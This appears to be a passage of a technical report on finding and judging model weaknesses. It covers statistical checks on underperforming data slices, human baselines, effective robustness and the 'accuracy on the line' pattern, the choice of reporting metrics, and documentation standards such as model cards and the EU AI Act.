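The condition must also occur in the data often enough to form a group. If 1 photograph in 500 shows an object from below, a set of 1,000 labelled photographs will contain about two of them, and no algorithm can tell a pattern from chance with two examples. Even the rarest slices planted in Domino's tests made up 1% of their class. If every photograph is taken at eye level, no clustering method will discover that the recogniser fails on images from a warehouse's floor camera.

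A language model can still suggest a condition that is missing from the data, because it draws on general knowledge. GH-ESD proposed that a detector might miss cars hidden behind trees, but the collection had too few examples to tell whether it did. Someone would have to photograph more of those cars and test the detector on them.

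## Telling a real failure from a misleading score

A search through many conditions will nearly always turn up some low scores, and a low score does not always mean that the model has a weakness. The sample may be small and unlucky, or the inputs may be so unclear that people get them wrong too. The drop may also be no larger than it is for other models with the same overall accuracy. In that case the drop still matters, but replacing one ordinary model with another probably won't fix it.

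### Low scores by chance

A model that is 92% accurate on every kind of input won't score exactly 92% on every slice. In a slice of 40 inputs it makes 3.2 errors on average, and the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 40) = 0.043

or 4.3 points. The binomial formula gives the chance of each possible number of errors. Eight or more errors, which means a score of 80% or less, have a chance of about 1.3%.

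That would be strong evidence against a model if somebody had suspected this one slice beforehand. A developer who checks 100 such slices has 100 opportunities for bad luck. If the slices are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows 80% or less is

1 − (1 − 0.0127)¹⁰⁰ = 0.72

or 72%, although the model has no weak slice at all. Real slices often overlap, which changes the exact figure, but the problem remains.

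The most convincing check is to test that single condition on new labelled inputs, as is recommended for automatically discovered slices. With 200 new inputs, the standard error is 1.9 points if the true accuracy is 92% and 2.8 points if it is 80%, so the two are easy to tell apart. The new score is also a better estimate of how bad the weakness is, because the developer did not use it to pick the slice. A team that can't collect new inputs can set aside half of its labelled data before the search, but this halves the size of every slice.

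Without fresh data, the developer can require stronger evidence before treating a slice as a real weakness. Developers usually measure this evidence with the p-value, the chance of a score this low or lower if the slice were no worse than the rest. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 for 100 slices. A slice of 40 inputs would then count as a weakness only if it scored 72.5% or less. This makes false alarms rare, but a slice with a true accuracy of 80% would score that low only about 16% of the time. Reducing both false alarms and missed weaknesses requires larger slices.

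The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices, rather than the chance of at least one false alarm. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with a threshold of k × 0.05 / 100, and reports every slice up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

### How Slice Finder limits false discoveries

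Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) built these statistical checks into Slice Finder, a search tool described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. They point out that even eight tests at the 0.05 level have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, and a search may involve thousands. Slice Finder works on tables in which every record has named features. A slice is a combination of feature values, such as "country is Germany and education is a bachelor's degree".

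The tool compares each slice S with its counterpart S′, which is all the other records. It first uses Welch's t-test, which suits groups of different size and spread:

t = (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ²_S / n_S + σ²_S′ / n_S′)

μ is a group's average loss, σ² is the variance of the losses and n is the number of records. The larger t is, the less likely it is that chance explains the difference. In a big enough table, even a trivial difference gives a large t, so Slice Finder also computes an effect size:

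φ = √2 × (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

A φ of 1 means that the losses differ by about one standard deviation, however many records there are. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The user sets the minimum φ.

Chung and colleagues examine a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, an effect size of 0.28. For people in professional occupations the loss was higher, at 0.45, but the effect size was only 0.18. They were compared with people in all other occupations, whose loss was about 0.33, so their loss was less unusual than the raw figure suggests.

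Slice Finder starts with slices defined by a single feature. If a slice passes both tests, the tool reports it without dividing it further. If the slice fails either test, the tool adds a second feature and tests again. Among slices with the same number of features, it tests the largest first.

Neither of the usual corrections suits this search, because the user can keep asking for more slices and nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be. Chung and colleagues use α-investing, which treats the permitted error rate α as a budget. Each test spends some of it and each discovery earns some back. Slice Finder stakes the whole budget on every test, which makes sense only if most of the real weaknesses turn up early in the search. The method keeps

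E(V) / E(R) ≤ α

where V is the number of false discoveries, R is the number of all discoveries, and E is the average over many searches. With α at 0.05, about one reported slice in 20 would be false at most.

Chung and colleagues planted weak slices by flipping labels at random, and their tool found them more accurately than clustering did. In those experiments they assumed that every slice was statistically significant, so the results don't show how well the tool controls false discoveries. One version of the search reported a slice of seven people in census data, defined by four conditions, which shows why the significance test matters. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a later tool, requires a minimum slice size as well as a small p-value.

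Favouring large slices helps a company raise its average accuracy, but it may hide a rare condition with serious consequences. Slice Finder also can't identify slices such as "informal" or "seen from below" unless somebody has recorded style or camera angle as a feature.

### Inputs that are hard for people too

A human baseline, the score people get on the same inputs, shows whether the inputs contain enough information to get the answer right. If people do as badly as the model under the new condition, the inputs may be harder. If people lose almost no accuracy, the model has missed something the inputs contain. In Miller and colleagues' question-answering study, people's scores fell far less than the models' did on Amazon reviews, so harder questions account for only a small part of the models' loss.

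Comparing a model's scores on two tests could be badly misleading without human scores on both. Miller and colleagues note that people's scores on two question sets, SQuAD and NewsQA, differ by 10 points. Someone who saw a model's score fall by 12 points between the two might blame the model, even though the difference in difficulty between the tests accounts for most of the drop.

The result also depends on who answers the questions. Miller and colleagues answered them themselves because paid workers didn't know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually contains and got no feedback. Their scores on the original questions were much better than the published scores of paid workers. Careful, practised people provide the right baseline for judging whether a question can be answered, but their scores overstate how well an average worker would do.

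Viewing time matters just as much. The people Ollikka and colleagues tested took two seconds on average when they had no time limit, and their scores on turned objects fell sharply when the picture disappeared after a fraction of a second. An earlier study showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds and concluded that networks were closing the gap with people. The two results don't contradict each other, because the earlier study mostly distorted texture and did not turn the objects. Still, a short viewing time can lower people's scores, so that a weakness of the model looks like a difficult picture. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) found that paid workers labelled images least accurately after seeing them for 100 milliseconds, much more accurately after one second, and slightly less accurately after two and a half.

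The form of the question can raise or lower people's scores. In Ollikka and colleagues' study, students in Finland chose between two labels in Finnish. Some of their few errors seem to have been keyboard slips or misunderstood labels. The labels could also act as a hint for anyone who didn't recognise the object at first.

Recent guidance addresses differences between how people and AI systems are tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a comparison with the general population, but a test on X-rays needs radiologists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers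 recruited them, and any important difference between the human test and the AI one. The same details would be equally useful for a test of slang or camera angles.

When a separate human test isn't feasible, the labelling process can suggest which images people find hard. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) measured how long people took to label each image and how much they disagreed. Both people and models were less accurate on images that took longer to label or drew more disagreement. However, the images that were hard for models were not the same set as those that were hard for people, so a model's errors are a poor measure of human difficulty.

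When Abbas and Deny's hammerhead shark is seen from angles that hide its head, the correct label is known from the 3D model but isn't obvious from the picture. Most people would probably make the same mistake as the network. A marine biologist might recognise the species from its body or fins, so whether the picture is too hard depends on who is looking at it.

Suppose 100 pictures show a hammerhead shark, and its head is hidden in 30 of them. A network gets 63 of the 70 clear pictures right and 5 of the other 30, so it scores 68% overall but 90% on the pictures with enough information to identify the species. The tester could leave out the 30, accept "shark" as correct for them, or report them separately. Reporting them separately is usually best, because anyone installing an underwater camera would find it useful to know that some angles hide the species.

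In a forced choice between "hammerhead" and "tiger shark", people who can't tell which the shark is will guess and get half right, which looks like partial recognition. Ollikka and colleagues avoided wrong labels that a non-specialist would confuse with the right one, such as a similar breed of dog. This made their test fairer, but it also left pictures like the shark out of their human scores. A test that allowed "can't tell" as an answer could include them.

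Testers can also leave out too many difficult pictures. People need longer to recognise objects seen from unusual angles, so removing every picture that people fail to recognise at a glance would remove many of the pictures the test is meant to cover.

Rewriting a text informally may change its correct label. In the paired example above, a company had 200 formal messages rewritten informally, and its classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 85%. Suppose the classifier has only two labels, and three people who read only the informal versions disagree with the original label on 10 of them. Eight of these are among the 24 messages that the classifier got right in the formal version and wrong in the informal one, and it got the other two right both times. With the new labels, the classifier gains eight correct answers and loses two, so it scores 176 of 200, or 88%, on the informal messages, and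 a third of the apparent loss came from labels that no longer fitted the text.

### Whether the drop was predictable

A model's score on a new test set is often closely related to its score on the old one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image recognisers under 213 conditions. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures against its accuracy on another collection, and the points for standard models fell close to a line. The fit's r², which is 1 when every point is exactly on the line, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, the repeat of the original test, and 0.95 for ObjectNet, which has random angles and backgrounds.

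The line is straight only after a change of scale, because accuracy can't go above 100%. Taori and colleagues used the log-odds, log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the accuracy. Suppose a new condition cuts the odds of a right answer to a quarter, which gives a straight line on this scale:

- a model with 80% on the old test has odds of 4 to 1, which become 1 to 1, or 50%
- a model with 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 2.25 to 1, or 69%
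- a model with 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which become 4.75 to 1, or 83%

The drops are 30, 21 and 12 points, although all three models are on the same line. The model with the smallest drop is more accurate in general and has no special resistance to the new condition.

Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its old score. In the invented example, a model that fell from 90% to 75% would have an effective robustness of about +6 points. A model that fell from 95% to 78% would have −5, although it scored higher on the new test than the first model.

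Miller and colleagues' question-answering models also fell roughly on a line when their scores on Reddit or Amazon text were plotted against their scores on the original Wikipedia test, with r² of about 0.9 for each. BERT led BiDAF by 15.5 points on the original test, so the Amazon line predicts a lead of 21 points on reviews. The actual lead was about 25, so BERT's better Wikipedia score predicts most of its advantage there. People scored well above the line.

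In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general the pattern is with more than 3,000 trained models. These included simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. The r² was 0.98 both for satellite images from later years and for a program that estimated the poses of rendered objects under new lighting and textures. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved the model along the line but not off it.

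A drop in accuracy is still a real failure when the line predicts it. The shared line on ObjectNet shows that ordinary networks had a common weakness, which harms their users as much as a fault in one model would. The line helps a tester choose a remedy. If a model is on the line, switching to a more accurate ordinary model should help by a predictable amount, but closing the rest of the gap needs something else, such as different training data. If the model is well below the line, it may have a fault of its own. To draw the line, a tester has to run several comparable models on both test sets, and a line through only three or four points is unreliable.

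In Taori and colleagues' tests, training on more varied data was the main thing that raised models above the line, but the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 points above it, one trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above, and one trained on 300 million pictures was slightly below. A model can also have high effective robustness, the distance above the line, and still be less accurate than other models. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes were 6.7 points above the line on a test with neighbouring video frames, yet they scored on average 8.5 points lower on that test than the same kind of network without the special training. For that reason Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much the training changes accuracy on the new test.

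### Where the line breaks down

Miller, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data does not always closely predict accuracy on new data. On tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was also only loosely related to accuracy on pictures with added random noise (r² of 0.44).

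Wildlife cameras are the exception most relevant to viewpoint. The cameras differ in angle, lighting and background, and models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife pictures. Miller, Taori and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may have helped the first group handle new camera positions. They did not test this, but the results on satellite pictures, which are always taken from above, are consistent with it. Training on ImageNet first did not move models off the line for those pictures.

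Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models that scored better on familiar data scored worse on new data. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut that gives wrong answers on the new data. For example, a model that learned to recognise cows by the grass they stand on may mislabel camels photographed on grass.

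Teney and colleagues used the same tissue slides and retrained only the last layer of a trained network, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, longer training slightly improved the score at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern became clearer when they trained sets of 24 last layers and penalised them for relying on the same features. It vanished when they plotted only the networks trained for ten passes and mixed the different starting networks together. Earlier studies sampled models that way, which may be why they missed the pattern. Teney and colleagues also found that higher ordinary scores went with lower scores on unfamiliar data, to some extent, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. This is another reason not to choose between versions of a model by their ordinary score alone.

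Vision-language encoders such as CLIP complicate the method further. CLIP is above the line for ImageNet models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that changing the size of the training set alone does not change effective robustness, so size is not the cause, but the content of the data does matter. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested CLIP models on drawings and sketches, and a model trained on natural pictures was much closer to the ImageNet models than one trained on renditions. Part of CLIP's apparent robustness may therefore come from similar drawings and sketches in its training data.

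A single score can hide how a model's robustness varies with the condition. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), CLIP models had higher effective robustness than other ImageNet models on six of ten visual factors. Models trained on one collection did better on changes of shape, while those trained on another did better on pose and background.

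The line used to predict a model's new score from its old one also depends on an agreed "old" test set, which is hard to choose when models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the old test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the old test was made from YFCC. Each group scored poorly on the data familiar to the other, so the line predicted a low new score and the actual score looked good by comparison. For a language model trained on much of the web, it is often unclear which text should count as familiar.

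### Which figure to report

Two message classifiers from the start of this report had the same average accuracy. The table adds an invented third.

| Classifier | Formal messages | Informal messages | Average, 5% informal | Worst group | Average, 40% informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97% | 60% | 95.15% | 60% | 82.2% |
| Second | 96% | 79% | 95.15% | 79% | 89.2% |
| Third | 82% | 80% | 81.9% | 80% | 81.2% |

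The average over the original test set doesn't distinguish the first two classifiers. Worst-group accuracy does, but it ranks the third classifier first by one point. The third makes more than four times as many errors on formal messages as the second, and its average is better only if informal messages exceed 93% of the traffic. Because worst-group accuracy ignores how common each group is, it is suitable when the future mix is unknown or every group has an equal claim to good service, but not when the mix is known and all errors are equally serious.

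Worst-group accuracy is also sensitive to chance, because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates. If a model is 92% accurate on each of ten groups and the test has 100 inputs per group, its lowest score will be about 88% on average. Splitting the same data into more groups lowers worst-group accuracy further, although the model hasn't changed. Two models can be compared on this measure only if they are tested on the same inputs, divided into the same groups. The measure leaves out any condition that nobody has listed as a group.

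The average reweighted to expected use is the best single figure for a company that knows its traffic. It can mislead if the forecast mix is wrong or if the messages within a condition change. It is also less certain when a small slice gets a large weight. With 500 informal messages in the test, the 82.2% for the first classifier is accurate to within about 1.7 points. With only 50 informal messages in a test of 1,000, the margin would be about 5.5 points, because those 50 would determine 40% of the result.

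If a report gives the accuracy and number of inputs for each condition, readers can compute any of the other figures. For the first classifier, a useful entry would be "informal messages: 60% of 500, 95% interval 56% to 64%", next to the formal score and a human score. Checking many conditions brings back the problem of repeated testing, so the report should also state how many the team checked and which it chose beforehand. Accuracy may be the wrong measure if the mix of answers also changes. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) therefore compares models by macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so that a common class can't dominate.

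Koh and colleagues' WILDS builds some of these choices into the benchmark. Its satellite task trains on pictures from 2002 to 2013, tests on pictures from 2016 to 2018, and scores a model by its accuracy in the region where it does worst. Its wildlife task tests only on pictures from cameras that weren't used in training. Researchers can't raise their scores on these tasks by improving only on the easiest regions or on familiar cameras.

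*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a short document for each released model, with results split by group so that buyers could compare models on more than an overall score. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposal covers instruments and surroundings as well as groups of people, so a card for an image recogniser could list results by camera position. The proposal also calls for results on combinations of factors, which can expose a weakness that results for single factors hide. However, each combination has fewer test inputs, so chance has more influence on its score. The proposal noted that few test sets suitable for such splits existed at the time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer format, joins the reported scores to records of the test runs and details of the benchmarks. The standard is permissive, so a developer can still leave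 out conditions where a model does poorly.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use that give the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it (Article 13). Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include accuracy for such groups too. These provisions on groups could cover speakers of a dialect if they form a recognisable group. They would not cover low camera angles or hurried typing, but a developer who knows that either one lowers accuracy would have to disclose it as a circumstance. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for each group or specify how many test inputs a group needs, so a developer could report a figure based on 40 examples and still comply.
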